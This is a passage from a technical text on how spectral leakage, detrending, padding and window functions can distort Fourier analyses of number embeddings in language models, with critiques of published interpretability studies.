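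Whatever the full explanation, adding one number cannot have removed the pattern from the other 360. With 360 rows, X(180) is the sum of the even rows minus the sum of the odd rows, or 180 times the difference between their averages. Adding a row for one more even number hardly changes that difference. The missing peak is therefore an artifact, and the T = 2 component is present in both tables. Kantamneni and Tegmark also treat this component as real, because fits that include it affect the model's answers. A later chapter covers this kind of test.

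### Offsets in other published ranges

If N is a multiple of T plus r extra rows, the wave runs r/T of a cycle past a whole number of cycles. One extra row therefore causes more leakage for short periods than for long ones. The next table gives the number of cycles in ranges from three studies and the share of the wave's amplitude that remains in the nearest bin of an ordinary DFT.

| Numbers | Rows | T = 10 | T = 5 | T = 2.5 | T = 2 |
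|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, main analysis | 360 | 36 (100%) | 72 (100%) | 144 (100%) | 180 (100%) |
| GPT-J, one more | 361 | 36.1 (98%) | 72.2 (94%) | 144.4 (76%) | 180.5 (64%) |
| GPT-2-XL, 0 to 520 | 521 | 52.1 (98%) | 104.2 (94%) | 208.4 (76%) | 260.5 (64%) |
| Pythia-6.9B, 0 to 557 | 558 | 55.8 (94%) | 111.6 (76%) | 223.2 (94%) | 279 (100%) |
| Llama 3, 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 100 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 400 (100%) | 500 (100%) |

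Two models with identical number vectors could thus produce different spectra because their tokenizers stop at different numbers. In Pythia's full range, the parity peak would keep its height and the T = 5 peak would lose the most. Off-by-one errors are easy to make here. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe their range as 0 to 360, which is 361 numbers if both ends count, but the table they analyze has 360 rows.

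For GPT-2-XL, the offsets in the table don't apply to the published spectrum. Zhou and colleagues have 521 number embeddings but define their waves with periods of 520/k, so the periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 all fall exactly on a bin. The numbers 0 and 520 then have the same phase at every frequency, and the calculation is equivalent to a DFT over 520 rows in which the first row is the sum of those two vectors. This removes nearly all the leakage. However, one of the 521 waves, the sine of period 2, is zero at every whole number, so the set can't reproduce every possible embedding table exactly.

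Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the model on multiplication, and in that version the same analysis does find the component with a period of around 3.3 that is missing from their addition model.

Llama 3's 1,000 numbers contain a whole number of cycles at periods 2, 5 and 10, because 1,000 is 2³ × 5³. Fu and colleagues rely on this property in their theory. They prove that when T divides N, the total power at period T and its harmonics, divided by N, equals the variance between the average vectors of the T remainder classes. (Their DFT includes a factor of 1/√N.) For T = 10, this is the variance between the average vectors for numbers ending in 0, in 1, and so on.

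The identity fails for periods that do not divide 1,000. A wave of period 3 completes 333.33 cycles and keeps only 83% of its amplitude, so a spectrum over 1,000 numbers slightly understates period 3 relative to periods 2, 5 and 10. This does not affect Fu and colleagues' finding that remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 are hard to recover, because they used linear probes, which need no particular range. A comparison of the same periods by their peaks could use the first 630 numbers, because 630 is divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10.

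Sometimes a network has no reason to use waves that fit the table. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums up to 999, with every number a single token. They point out that the training examples are the same for addition mod 1000 and mod 1111. With one of their two optimizers, the networks developed peaks that matched no period of the decimal system. If a network learned a cycle of 1,111 numbers, its fifth frequency would complete five full cycles over 1,111 numbers but only 4.5 over the table of 1,000, so its peak would lose 36% of its height.

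### One row too many in modular addition

Leakage can occur even in modular addition if an analyst forgets to drop the row for the equals sign from the embedding table. For a network with p = 113 and the five key frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, the table would then have 114 rows. A wave of frequency k would complete 114k/113 cycles over those rows, which is not a whole number for any of the key frequencies.

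| Key frequency | Cycles over 114 rows | Amplitude in the nearest bin |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14.12 | 97% |
| 35 | 35.31 | 85% |
| 41 | 41.36 | 80% |
| 42 | 42.37 | 79% |
| 52 | 52.46 | 69% |

The peaks would still be visible, but their relative heights would be wrong, and new peaks would appear beside them. Bin 43 would receive 47% of the amplitude of frequency 42. Bin 42 would receive 45% of the amplitude of frequency 41, which could raise or lower the peak there depending on the phases of the two waves. The vector for the equals sign isn't part of either wave, and like any single spike, it would add the same amount to every bin.

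Relative heights also matter for the units-digit lookup from the previous chapter. Over 1,000 numbers, its five peaks are equally tall. Over 361 numbers, periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 have offsets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the peaks descend in steps from 98% to 64%. These steps come entirely from the one row beyond 360, but a reader might take them as evidence that the network represents the last digit more strongly than parity.

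### Misread periods and limited resolution

A DFT of N rows has bins only at the periods N/k, where k is a whole number. With 361 rows, the peak for T = 10 appears in bin 36, whose period is 10.03, and the peak for T = 5 appears at 5.01. Errors this small are unlikely to mislead anyone. But the relative error is about δ/k, where δ is the distance in bins between the true frequency and bin k, so it grows quickly for slow waves, which have small k.

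For example, the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark includes a period of 100, which does not divide 360, so a wave with this period completes 3.6 cycles over their table. No bin has a period of 100, so the wave appears mainly in bin 4 (period 90), at 76% of its amplitude, and bin 3 (period 120), at 50%. They say that they are cautious about slow components and chose 100 partly because the number system is decimal. Their caution is fair, because the spectrum alone could provide little evidence for that exact period.

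A second example comes from their analysis of how individual neurons raise or lower the scores of the 199 possible answers to their addition problems, the numbers from 0 to 198. They were surprised to find 200 among the common periods. A DFT over 199 numbers has no period of 200. The nearest is 199, in bin 1, so "200" here means one cycle over the whole range. They suggest that it separates answers below 100 from answers above. It may, but bin 1 also collects other slow changes, as the next chapter shows.

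To allow for misread periods, the analysis of neuron inputs counts any period within 5% of the target as a match. This tolerance is reasonable but uneven. If the DFT runs over the 199 possible sums, the tolerance covers five bins for T = 2, four for T = 5, two for T = 10 and one for T = 100. Peaks scattered at random over the spectrum would therefore match T = 2 five times as often as T = 100.

The number of rows also limits how close in frequency two waves can be before they merge into one peak. Tian and colleagues use the standard criterion that two waves are distinguishable only if their frequencies differ by at least one bin, which is 1/N for N rows. Near a period T, the periods must therefore differ by about T²/N. With 360 rows, the limit is 0.01 at T = 2, 0.28 at T = 10 and 28 at T = 100, so the spectrum can distinguish a period of 10 from one of 10.5, but not a period of 100 from one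 of 110. Distinguishing closer periods requires more numbers, but a model has a limited set of single-token numbers.

### What adding zeros changes

Analysts sometimes zero-pad a table, which means adding rows of zeros before the transform. The zeros add nothing to the sum that defines X(k), but the longer table gives more closely spaced bins, so the DFT samples the same Dirichlet curve at more points.

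For the 361 numbers of GPT-J, adding 361 rows of zeros would double the number of bins. A wave of period 2 would fall exactly on bin 361 of the new table and regain its full height. This would be a simple way to test why the peak disappeared. If it returned, the old bins had missed the top of the curve. If it stayed low, something else was responsible. (The analyst should first subtract each column's mean, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did. Otherwise the step down to zero adds slow waves of its own.)

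Padding leaves leakage in place and can make it visible in a spectrum that showed none. Over 360 rows, a wave of period 10 appears only in bin 36. After padding to 720 rows, its peak is in bin 72, but bins 71 and 73 have 64% of the peak's height, bins 69 and 75 have 21%, and odd bins farther out have progressively less. These values lie on the Dirichlet curve, which the original bins sampled only at its peak and zeros. Someone who marked every local maximum in the padded spectrum would report several frequencies for one wave.

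Two waves that were too close to separate also stay merged, because the zeros contain no information about how the waves continue. Padding makes the plotted peak smoother, but the peak's width still depends on the 360 real rows.

### Choosing the range, varying it and fitting the wave

The simplest remedy is to make N a multiple of every period under study. Any multiple of 10 works for periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. To include T = 100, the number of rows in the table must be a multiple of 100, which means 300 for GPT-J, 500 for GPT-2-XL and Pythia, and all 1,000 for Llama 3. Shortening a table leaves out some numbers and reduces the frequency resolution.

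Choosing N to fit whole cycles of the expected periods also favors those periods. With 360 rows, the peak for T = 10 keeps its full height, while the peak for T = 7, a wave that completes 51.43 cycles, keeps 72%. This choice can't create a wave absent from the vectors, but it can change which of two similar peaks looks taller. If a period is unexpectedly missing, the analyst should repeat the transform with a range that fits whole cycles of it.

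Another option is to compute the spectrum for many values of N. Each time N increases by one, a real wave keeps its period T and gains 1/T of a cycle, so the height of its peak rises and falls predictably. For parity, the height alternates between 100% and 64%. For T = 5, it repeats the sequence 100%, 94%, 76%, 76%, 94%. If a peak stays in the same bin for every N, its period grows with the range, which suggests a slow trend rather than a cycle.

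*A Digital Twin of the FPGA Digital Signal Processing Chain for MKIDs* (2026) deliberately uses leakage to detect changes in a signal's periodicity. It describes a simulation of the electronics that read out superconducting detectors. A test tone gives sharp lines in a transform of 2¹⁶ samples and broadened lines in one of 2¹⁶ − 1. The tone completes about 4,000 cycles, so the missing sample creates an offset of only 0.06 cycles and lowers the peak by less than 1%, but the broadening is still visible.

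The third remedy does without bins altogether. For a trial period T, linear regression finds the values of c, A and B that make

c + A·cos(2πn/T) + B·sin(2πn/T)

as close as possible to the column, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared errors. The analyst repeats this for a fine grid of periods and keeps the one with the smallest total error over all columns. For T = 2, the sine is zero at every whole number and drops out, and A is half the difference between the average even row and the average odd row. The fit therefore recovers parity at full strength from 361 rows as easily as from 360.

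Least squares can locate a single wave much more precisely than the spacing of the bins. If a column of 361 values contains a wave of period 10 and random noise with a standard deviation equal to the wave's amplitude, the standard error of the fitted period is about 0.01 at best. Fitting many columns that share the period reduces the error further, so the method can distinguish a period of 10 from one of 10.03. It is less effective at separating two waves that differ by much less than one bin, because their curves look nearly alike over the whole range and small amounts of noise cause large changes in the fitted strengths.

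If a table contains several waves, the regression should include them all at once. Waves are correlated over incomplete cycles, so fitting them one at a time attributes part of one wave to another. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit their helix this way on the numbers 0 to 99, where the waves are uncorrelated with one another because all four periods divide 100. They kept the periods fixed, so their regression measures how well a period of 100 fits but cannot show whether 90 or 110 would fit better.

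## Trends and jumps that look like slow waves, and what detrending does

A straight line is not periodic, but its spectrum has tall peaks at low frequencies. Vectors that represent numbers contain linear trends because numbers differ in size. In GPT-J, for example, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the first principal component of the vectors for 0 to 99, the direction along which they vary most, is nearly a linear function of the number.

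### The spectrum of a straight line

If a column rises by R/N in every row, its total rise over N steps is R. Its spectrum is quickest to find from the differences between neighbouring rows. The DFT treats the last row as the one before row 0, so every difference is R/N except the one at row 0, where the column drops back to its start and the difference is R/N − R. The differences are therefore the sum of a constant, which affects only bin 0, and a single spike of size R. A single spike has a flat spectrum, so the DFT of the differences has magnitude R in every bin except bin 0.

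Taking differences multiplies each coefficient by 1 − e^(−2πik/N), which has magnitude 2 sin(πk/N). Dividing by this factor gives the spectrum of the line itself:

|X(k)| = R / (2 sin(πk/N)).

A wave of amplitude A has height NA/2 in its bin, or 500A for 1,000 rows. (At T = 2 the height is 1,000A, because that bin has no mirror copy.) The next table compares the two for Llama 3's 1,000 single-token numbers.

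| Period | Height of the line | Amplitude of a wave with the same height |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (bin 1) | 159R | 0.32R |
| 100 | 16R | 0.032R |
| 10 | 1.6R | 0.0032R |
| 5 | 0.85R | 0.0017R |
| 2 | 0.5R | 0.0005R |

A linear trend appears in bin 1 as a wave whose amplitude is almost a third of the trend's total rise. The trend is hardly visible at periods of 2, 5 and 10, so it is a poor explanation for the peaks found there in language models.

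A trend is easier to mistake for a wave in a shorter table. At a fixed period, the height of a straight line in the spectrum does not depend on the number of rows, N, whereas the height of a wave grows with N. With 100 rows, the line is as high at T = 10 as a wave of amplitude 0.032R, which is ten times the matching amplitude with 1,000 rows.

Two features help to identify a straight-line trend. First, its heights fall smoothly, roughly as 1/k, with no bin standing out above its neighbours. Over 1,000 rows, bins 9, 10 and 11 have heights of 17.7R, 15.9R and 14.5R, so a real wave of period 100 would have to raise bin 10 above this slope. Second, the phases are the same in every column, except that they reverse where a column falls instead of rising. Plotted in the plane of a single frequency, a pure trend therefore moves the numbers back and forth along a line, never round a circle. This second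 check fails if the columns bend in different ways, because smooth curves of different shapes can together form a loop (a later chapter on principal component analysis explains why they often do).

### The jump at 100

When Kantamneni and Tegmark extended the range of numbers to 360, the first principal component jumped at 100. They concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, and they restricted the helix to the numbers 0 through 99.

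The differences also give the spectrum of a jump. If a column is flat except for a step of height H at row M, its differences contain a spike of H at row M and a spike of −H at row 0, where the table wraps around. The result is

|X(k)| = H · |sin(πkM/N)| / sin(πk/N).

In a table of 360 rows, a step of height H at 100 produces amplitudes of 0.49H in bin 1, 0.31H in bin 2, 0.11H in bin 3 and 0.05H in bin 4. A wave of period 100 would appear in bins 3 and 4, so the step interferes with detecting one.

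The step contributes exactly zero at periods 2, 5 and 10, because 100 is a multiple of all three and the two spikes therefore have the same phase and cancel. The same happens with a step at 10, where numbers gain their second digit. A code for the number of digits therefore can't produce the familiar peaks at these periods.

A change at 100 can still distort a decimal peak if the wave changes there. Suppose a column contains a wave of period 10 only for the numbers from 100 to 359. Bin 36 then keeps 72% of the amplitude, and the bins on either side, with periods of 10.3 and 9.7, receive 24% each. These side peaks indicate that the wave's strength varies over the range. Transforming 0 to 99 and 100 to 359 separately avoids this problem and adds no leakage at period 10.

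### Slow waves in an addition model

Zhou and colleagues propose that slow waves give the rough size of a sum and fast waves give its finer properties, so the difference between a slow wave and a trend matters for their account. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", using numbers no larger than 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

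To follow the calculation, they applied the output weights to the model's internal vector after each layer and read off a provisional answer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. They also computed how much each attention layer and each MLP layer (a layer of neurons) adds to the score of every candidate answer from 0 to 520. In this part of the study, they took the Fourier transform over the candidate answers, not the input numbers.

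For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 favours all even numbers, and the attention output in layer 40 has its largest components at periods 5 and 10. The MLP layers also have strong slow components, which the attention layers lack. Zhou and colleagues split the spectrum into slow and fast components at component 50, which has a period of 520/50 = 10.4, so period 10 is just on the fast side.

They tested their account by filtering each layer's output as the model ran. The filter replaces the output with the closest vector that adds nothing to the candidates' scores at the unwanted frequencies.

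| Frequencies removed | From which layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.7% |
| Low | Attention and MLP | 5.9% |
| Low | Attention only | 99.1% |
| Low | MLP only | 35.9% |
| High | Attention and MLP | 27.1% |
| High | Attention only | 78.4% |
| High | MLP only | 98.1% |

The errors also fit the account. When the low frequencies were removed from the MLP layers, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still correct. When the high frequencies were removed from the attention layers, all errors were smaller than 6. When only the period-2 component was kept, the model got the parity of the answer right 99.6% of the time. When only the period-520 component was kept, it missed the exact answer more than 96% of the time, but its guesses formed a bell curve around the right value.

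The attention and MLP layers divide the work less cleanly than Zhou and colleagues suggest. Removing the low frequencies from attention raises the error rate from 0.3% to 0.9%, and removing the high frequencies from the MLPs raises it to 1.9%, though the authors write that neither change affects performance. Removing the high frequencies from the MLPs does far more harm once they are also gone from attention, lowering accuracy from 78.4% to 27.1%.

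Pretraining was necessary for the fast components. The same architecture, trained on the addition questions from random weights, reached 94.4% accuracy, and every answer was within 2 of the correct one. Neither its embedding nor its layers' outputs had peaks at short periods, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as using only low-frequency features. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached 54.0% from random weights but 100% when they gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept these fixed during training.

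### A wave or a sense of size

A "low-frequency feature" may be just a smooth function of a number's size rather than a wave. Suppose a network represents its estimate s of the sum as a position on a line and gives each candidate c the score −(c − s)². Apart from a constant, this equals 2sc − c², a straight line plus a parabola. With s = 108 and 520 candidates, about 99% of the power in this curve lies below component 50, although the network contains no cycle.

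Such a network would also behave much like the model trained from random weights. It would give the highest score to the whole number nearest to s, so its answer would be correct when the estimate is off by less than 0.5 and wrong by one when it is off by slightly more. If the errors are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.26 is enough for an accuracy of 94.4%. The trained model's results don't seem to require slow waves, and "no fast waves" would describe its spectrum more accurately than "only slow waves".

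The filter results hold whether the slow part of the scores is described as a parabola or as a set of slow waves. Removing that part lowered the fully trained model's accuracy from 99.7% to 5.9%, so the model needs whatever it contains. This is enough to show that the model uses information about size. But a filter that removes every period above 10.4 removes parabolas and slow waves equally well, so the drop in accuracy cannot show that the model computes by rotating angles around a large circle, as the modular network does.

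(The two filters are also of unequal size. With the cut at component 50, the low-frequency filter removes 98 of the 521 sines, cosines and constants, and the high-frequency filter removes 422. Comparing the damage fairly would require filters that remove equally many components chosen at random.)

Testing very small sums could distinguish the two descriptions. If the scores consist of waves with periods of 520/k that peak at the right answer, they repeat every 520. For 2 + 3, the candidates 15 and 515 would get the same score, because both are ten steps from 5 on a circle of 520. If the scores instead fall with distance along a number line, 515 would be one of the worst candidates.

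Zhou and colleagues report that 93% of GPT-J's addition errors are multiples of 10, as are 73% of those of the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 and all of those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They take this as a hint that these models use Fourier features too. The pattern does suggest that the models calculate the last digit and the overall size partly separately, but a table of last digits combined with a rough number line would produce the same errors, so the errors aren't enough to show that the models use Fourier features.

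A set of slow waves can also pass for a line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that a linear probe can recover a position in space or time from embeddings made of waves, even if only the slowest ones are available. The best probe adds up the waves as a truncated Fourier series of a straight line, and its error is the missing part of the series. For a line over a DFT table, the slowest wave accounts for 61% of the variance, the first three for 83% and the first five for 89%. A probe that reads off size accurately therefore doesn't prove that the model stores size on a line.

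### One turn of a circle

The helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark has the same ambiguity in its largest circle, because a wave of period 100 completes only one cycle over the numbers 0 to 99. The sine rises for a quarter of the range, falls for half of it and rises again, so its correlation with a straight line is −0.78. For a sine that completes m cycles, the size of the correlation is √6/(πm), or about 0.78/m, which is 0.08 for the wave of period 10.

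Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the directions their fit assigns to the components are mostly orthogonal, but that the direction of the period-100 sine resembles that of the line. Noise alone would produce some resemblance, because errors in the coefficients of two correlated terms are themselves correlated.

The printed formula for the helix may add to the overlap, because it contains the number a and the waves but no constant. If exactly this form was fitted to vectors with a mean of zero, the line would have to start at zero, while the data would run from negative to positive values. The fit would then recover only about 12% of a pure trend's slope, and a period-100 sine with an amplitude of 0.28R would make up most of the rest. Adding a constant to the formula prevents this.

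More flexible curves are even harder to distinguish from a single cycle. A cubic polynomial fitted over one cycle reproduces 99% of the variance of the sine and 92% of that of the cosine. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared their helix with polynomials that have equally many terms, and the complete helix did much better in their tests of the running model. But the complete helix also includes waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, which no low-degree polynomial can imitate. One could isolate the slow wave by comparing a line plus a single circle of period 100 with a cubic.

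Another of their tests shows that the slow curve is smooth. They fitted a helix with only the period of 100 to all numbers that do not end in 3, then projected the vectors for 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. Each landed about where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. An open arc would pass this test as easily as a circle, although only the circle would close and bring 99 back next to 0.

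Distances between the vectors provide some evidence of whether they form a closed circle, without the need to fit a model. On a circle of period 100, numbers 50 apart are farthest from each other and numbers 99 apart are neighbours. In GPT-J, the distance keeps growing with the gap over the whole range from 0 to 99, although less than proportionally. This rules out a closed circle as the dominant structure, but not the proposed helix, which combines a circle with a line.

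A longer range would be a better test. In Llama 3.1, the numbers from 100 to 999 span nine cycles of period 100 and avoid the changes at 10 and 100. A line and a wave are easy to separate over nine cycles, so a peak in bin 9 would be good evidence that the model tracks the last two digits.

### What subtracting a line removes

Analysts often detrend each column before the transform, usually by subtracting a least-squares straight line. This removes the slope's contribution to the spectrum, but it also removes the part of every wave that a straight line can fit.

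Subtracting a fitted line from a sine that completes m cycles removes 6/(π²m²) of the sine's variance, which is the square of its correlation with the line. The sine loses 61% of its variance if it completes one cycle, 15% for two, 7% for three and 0.6% for ten. A cosine loses practically nothing, because it is symmetric about the middle of the range. Detrending therefore barely changes peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in any table with a hundred or more numbers, where these waves complete at least ten cycles.

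When the numbers go round a circle only once, detrending turns the circle into an ellipse about two and a half times as long as it is wide. The sine keeps 39% of its amplitude in bin 1, while the cosine keeps all of it. Detrending also adds amplitude in other bins, including 30% of the sine's original amplitude in bin 2 and 20% in bin 3.

These new peaks are leakage caused by detrending, which is meant to prevent it. The original sine ends where it began, so it wraps around smoothly. The fitted line slopes, so subtracting it creates a jump between the two ends of 1.9 times the wave's amplitude.

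Detrending can also remove something the model uses. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the smooth dependence on size was essential, and detrending the vectors first would have removed much of it. Anyone who subtracts a line should report its slope alongside the spectrum.

### False cycles from a random walk

Subtracting a line is appropriate if a column consists of a line plus fluctuations that do not build up from row to row. In *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, Nelson and Kang (1981) studied a case that does not meet this condition, a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. They found that after detrending by least squares, the spectrum has a single peak at a period of 0.83 times the length of the data. The apparent cycle would last about 300 steps with 360 numbers and about 830 steps with 1,000.

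The number of cycles at the peak does not depend on the length of the random walk. Pollock (2014) explains in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics* that any stretch of a random walk has the same statistical properties as any other after suitable rescaling, so its large deviations from the fitted line always fill a similar share of the range. Pollock calculates that the peak is at 1.265 cycles over the whole sample, a period of 0.79 times the sample's length.

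An ordinary DFT has no bin at either period and shows most of the effect in bin 1. For a long random walk, the average power in bin k is proportional to 2/k² without detrending, (1.2 − 6/(π²k²))/k² after subtracting a least-squares line, and 1/k² after subtracting the line through the first and last points. The table gives these values as percentages of the power in bin 1 before detrending.

| Bin | No detrending | Line through the end points | Least-squares line |
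|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 11% | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 6% | 3% | 4% |

Detrending lowers the power in every frequency bin, so it does not add slow movement to the data. It removes the slowest movement and leaves a hump that is easy to mistake for a cycle. After least-squares detrending, bin 1 still holds 45% of the remaining power on average.

Pollock accepts the word "spurious" for a random walk but objects to applying the result to every series that drifts. Pollock argues that economic data rebound from real floors and ceilings, so their deviations from a trend may be genuine cycles. The comparison with a random walk also starts to break down, according to Pollock, once the detrended data contain more than two or three major cycles. This seems a sensible rule of thumb for number vectors too, where one slow cycle over the whole range is little evidence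 of real periodicity, but a dozen equal cycles need an explanation other than drift.

Distances between embeddings can help test whether an embedding's columns resemble random walks. In a random walk with many dimensions, the typical distance between two points grows with the square root of the gap between them. This is one possible explanation for the flattening that Kantamneni and Tegmark observed over the numbers 0 to 99. For 0 to 9, though, they found that distance grows in proportion to the gap, which suggests a smooth curve at short range.

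### Differences and moving averages

Another way to remove a trend is to replace each value by its difference from the one before. This turns a line into a constant, but it also multiplies the amplitude of a wave with period T by 2 sin(π/T), which is 2 at T = 2, 1.18 at T = 5, 0.62 at T = 10 and 0.06 at T = 100. If waves at periods 2 and 10 start out equally strong, the period-2 (parity) wave ends up more than three times as strong as the other. Pure noise gets a spectrum that rises towards T = 2. Differencing also removes a row from the table, and the remaining 359 or 999 rows no longer fit whole cycles of the decimal periods.

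Moving averages have the opposite bias. Slutzky (1937) gave the classic demonstration in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, replacing the last digits of numbers drawn in a Soviet government lottery with sums of ten neighbouring digits. The sums rose and fell in waves, and a stretch of them looked much like an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so the series changes gradually. Udny Yule found related effects at about the same time, and the creation of cycles by such filters is now named after both men (usually with the spelling Slutsky). Pollock gives the example of the long economic swings reported by Simon Kuznets, which E. Philip Howrey traced in 1968 to the processing of the data.

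An average over L rows multiplies a wave of period T by

sin(πL/T) / (L · sin(π/T)),

which is the Dirichlet kernel again. For L = 10, this factor is zero at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Someone who smoothed the columns of a number table over ten rows would erase every trace of the last digit.

Subtracting a moving average to remove a trend can instead amplify a wave. An average over 15 rows centred on each number multiplies a wave of period 10 by −0.22, so subtracting the average makes that wave 22% larger. In a column of pure noise, the subtraction produces a broad hump near a period of 10.5, with about 50% more power than before. The hump is wider than the one-bin spike of a true decimal wave, but the difference may be hard to see in a short table.

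*Spurious Periodicities in Cliometric Series* (Kufenko, 2016) uses these opposite biases to test for cycles in historical economic data. A cycle counts as real only if it stands out from noise both after a filter that favours slow waves and after differencing. Cycles of 3 to 5 years and 7 to 11 years passed, but those of 15 to 25 years did not. The same test would suit a doubtful peak in a number table.

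### Which line to subtract

Detrending with a straight line usually means subtracting either the least-squares line or the line through the first and last values. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team that described the pizza algorithm) compared the two in *DropoutTS*. Their method helps forecasting networks cope with noisy data. It uses a Fourier transform to estimate how noisy each input is, and the data must be detrended first.

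One comparison of detrending methods used four difficult cases: a line with one wrong value at the start, a seasonal wave cut off partway through its cycle, a curved trend with noise at the end, and a step up followed by a sensor failure in the last reading. In the sensor case, the line through the first and last points was flat and missed the step. The least-squares line gave the smallest errors at the edges in all four cases.

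The choice of detrending also affected forecasts. On synthetic data, the average squared error was 1.08 with the least-squares line, 1.57 with the line through the end points and 1.64 without detrending. The same forecasting network without the method had an error of 1.16, so the method reduced the error only with the least-squares line and increased it in the other two cases. These figures measure the quality of forecasts, not spectra, but the reason for the difference applies to both.

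In a number table, the line through the end points depends entirely on the vectors for 0 and the last number, and 0 is not a typical number. If the vector for 0 is off by Q in some column, subtracting this line introduces a false ramp with a rise of Q, which appears in bin 1 as a wave of amplitude 0.32Q. Subtracting a least-squares line introduces a ramp with a rise of only 6Q/N, which is less than 1% of Q for 1,000 numbers.

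Subtracting the line through the end points has one advantage that the four cases do not cover. It leaves a wave that completes whole cycles almost unchanged, because such a wave ends close to where it started. Subtracting the least-squares line, by contrast, squashed the circle in the earlier example. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the least-squares line when they extend the method in *Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation*. This makes sense for data with unreliable end points and no guarantee of whole cycles.

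### Fitting the line and the waves together

With a regression that contains both the trend and the waves, there is no need to choose. The wave regression from the previous chapter needs only one more term, s·n:

c + s·n + A·cos(2πn/T) + B·sin(2πn/T)

If the column consists of a line and a one-cycle sine, this fit recovers both at their full amplitude. Fitting and subtracting the line first would leave the sine with 39% of its amplitude. Fitting the sine first would be no better, because it would absorb part of the line, with an amplitude of 0.32R.

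Including the line in the fit makes the estimate of the sine's coefficient less precise, because the two overlap. Over a single cycle, the standard error is 1.6 times as large as it would be without the line. Over three cycles the increase is under 4%, and over ten it is negligible. A large standard error is more useful than a wrong estimate with a small one, because it shows that the data can hardly distinguish the wave from the trend.

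For GPT-J's full range, the regression should also allow the constant and the slope to change at 100. The analyst can then replace the slowest wave with a quadratic and a cubic term and compare the errors on numbers left out of the fit. The omitted numbers should form a block at the end of the range, because a polynomial can fill scattered gaps as easily as a wave can. If the polynomial predicts the block as well as the wave does, the evidence supports only a smooth dependence on size.

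## What a window function gains and loses

When a wave stops partway through a cycle, it leaves a jump between the two ends of the table that subtracting a line does not remove. Engineers usually multiply the data by a window whose weights fall towards zero at both ends, so that the ends nearly meet. This reveals weak waves that leakage would have hidden, but it also widens every peak and gives little weight to the numbers at the ends of the range.

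### The window in every finite table

Kovach and Gander (2015), in *The demodulated band transform*, point out that any finite recording already has a window. The table for 0 to 999 is an endless table multiplied by weights of 1 for those numbers and 0 for all others. Engineers call these weights the rectangular window, and an analyst who applies no other window is using this one.

Multiplying the rows by weights w(n) blurs the spectrum with the transform of the weights, W:

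X_w(k) = (1/N) Σ W(j)·X(k − j), with the sum running over all N bins j.

The Hann window, w(n) = 0.5 − 0.5·cos(2πn/N), consists of a constant and one slow cosine, so only three terms of the sum remain:

X_w(k) = ½·X(k) − ¼·X(k − 1) − ¼·X(k + 1).

Harris (1978), in *On the Use of Windows for Harmonic Analysis*, warns that much of the literature has plus signs here. Plus signs give the weights 0.5 + 0.5·cos(2πn/N), which keep the jump at the ends and discard the middle of the data.

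The Hamming window, 0.54 − 0.46·cos(2πn/N), is slightly above zero at its ends. The table compares all three windows, using figures from Harris (1976), *Windows, Harmonic Analysis, and the Discrete Fourier Transform*, and Heinzel, Rüdiger and Schilling (2002), *Spectrum and spectral density estimation by the Discrete Fourier transform (DFT)*. The main lobe is the central hump that a single wave produces in a finely sampled spectrum, and the side lobes are the smaller humps on either side.

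| | Rectangular | Hann | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main lobe, from zero to zero | 2 bins | 4 bins | 4 bins |
| Main lobe, at half its height | 1.21 bins | 2.00 bins | 1.81 bins |
| Highest side lobe | 22% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Amplitude lost half a bin off | 36% | 15% | 18% |
| Noise power relative to a wave's peak | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.36 |

The Hamming window has the lowest side lobes near the peak, but they shrink slowly farther out because the window does not taper fully to zero at its ends. The Hann window's side lobes shrink much faster. Heinzel and colleagues report that, twenty bins from the peak, the side lobes are about 1.6% of the peak amplitude for the rectangular window and 0.004% for Hann.

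A window also lowers every peak, because most of its weights are below 1. Dividing the spectrum by the sum of the weights corrects this, and the percentages in this chapter include that correction.

### A wave that fits the range

A wave of period 10 completes 36 cycles over 360 numbers. With the rectangular window, the whole wave appears in bin 36. With the Hann window, bin 36 keeps its full height, but bins 35 and 37 reach half that height. Those two bins correspond to periods of 10.29 and 9.73, and the vectors contain no waves with those periods, so the values there are artifacts in the strict sense.

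Fedderke and colleagues saw the same effect with a smoother window, sin⁸(πn/N). When each of their three test waves completed a whole number of cycles in the range, the window only widened the peaks.

Noise makes the comparison slightly worse for the Hann window, which raises the background relative to the wave. On the median-based scale of Fu and colleagues, this would lower a peak by about a third if the wave completes a whole number of cycles in their 1,000 numbers.

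### A wave half a bin off, with a trend

A wave of period 10 completes 35.5 cycles over the first 355 numbers, so its frequency falls halfway between two bins. This is the worst case for the rectangular window.

| Distance from the wave | Rectangular | Hann | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bins | 64% | 85% | 82% |
| 1.5 bins | 21% | 17% | 11% |
| 2.5 bins | 13% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 3.5 bins | 9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
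| 10.5 bins | 3% | 0.03% | 0.4% |

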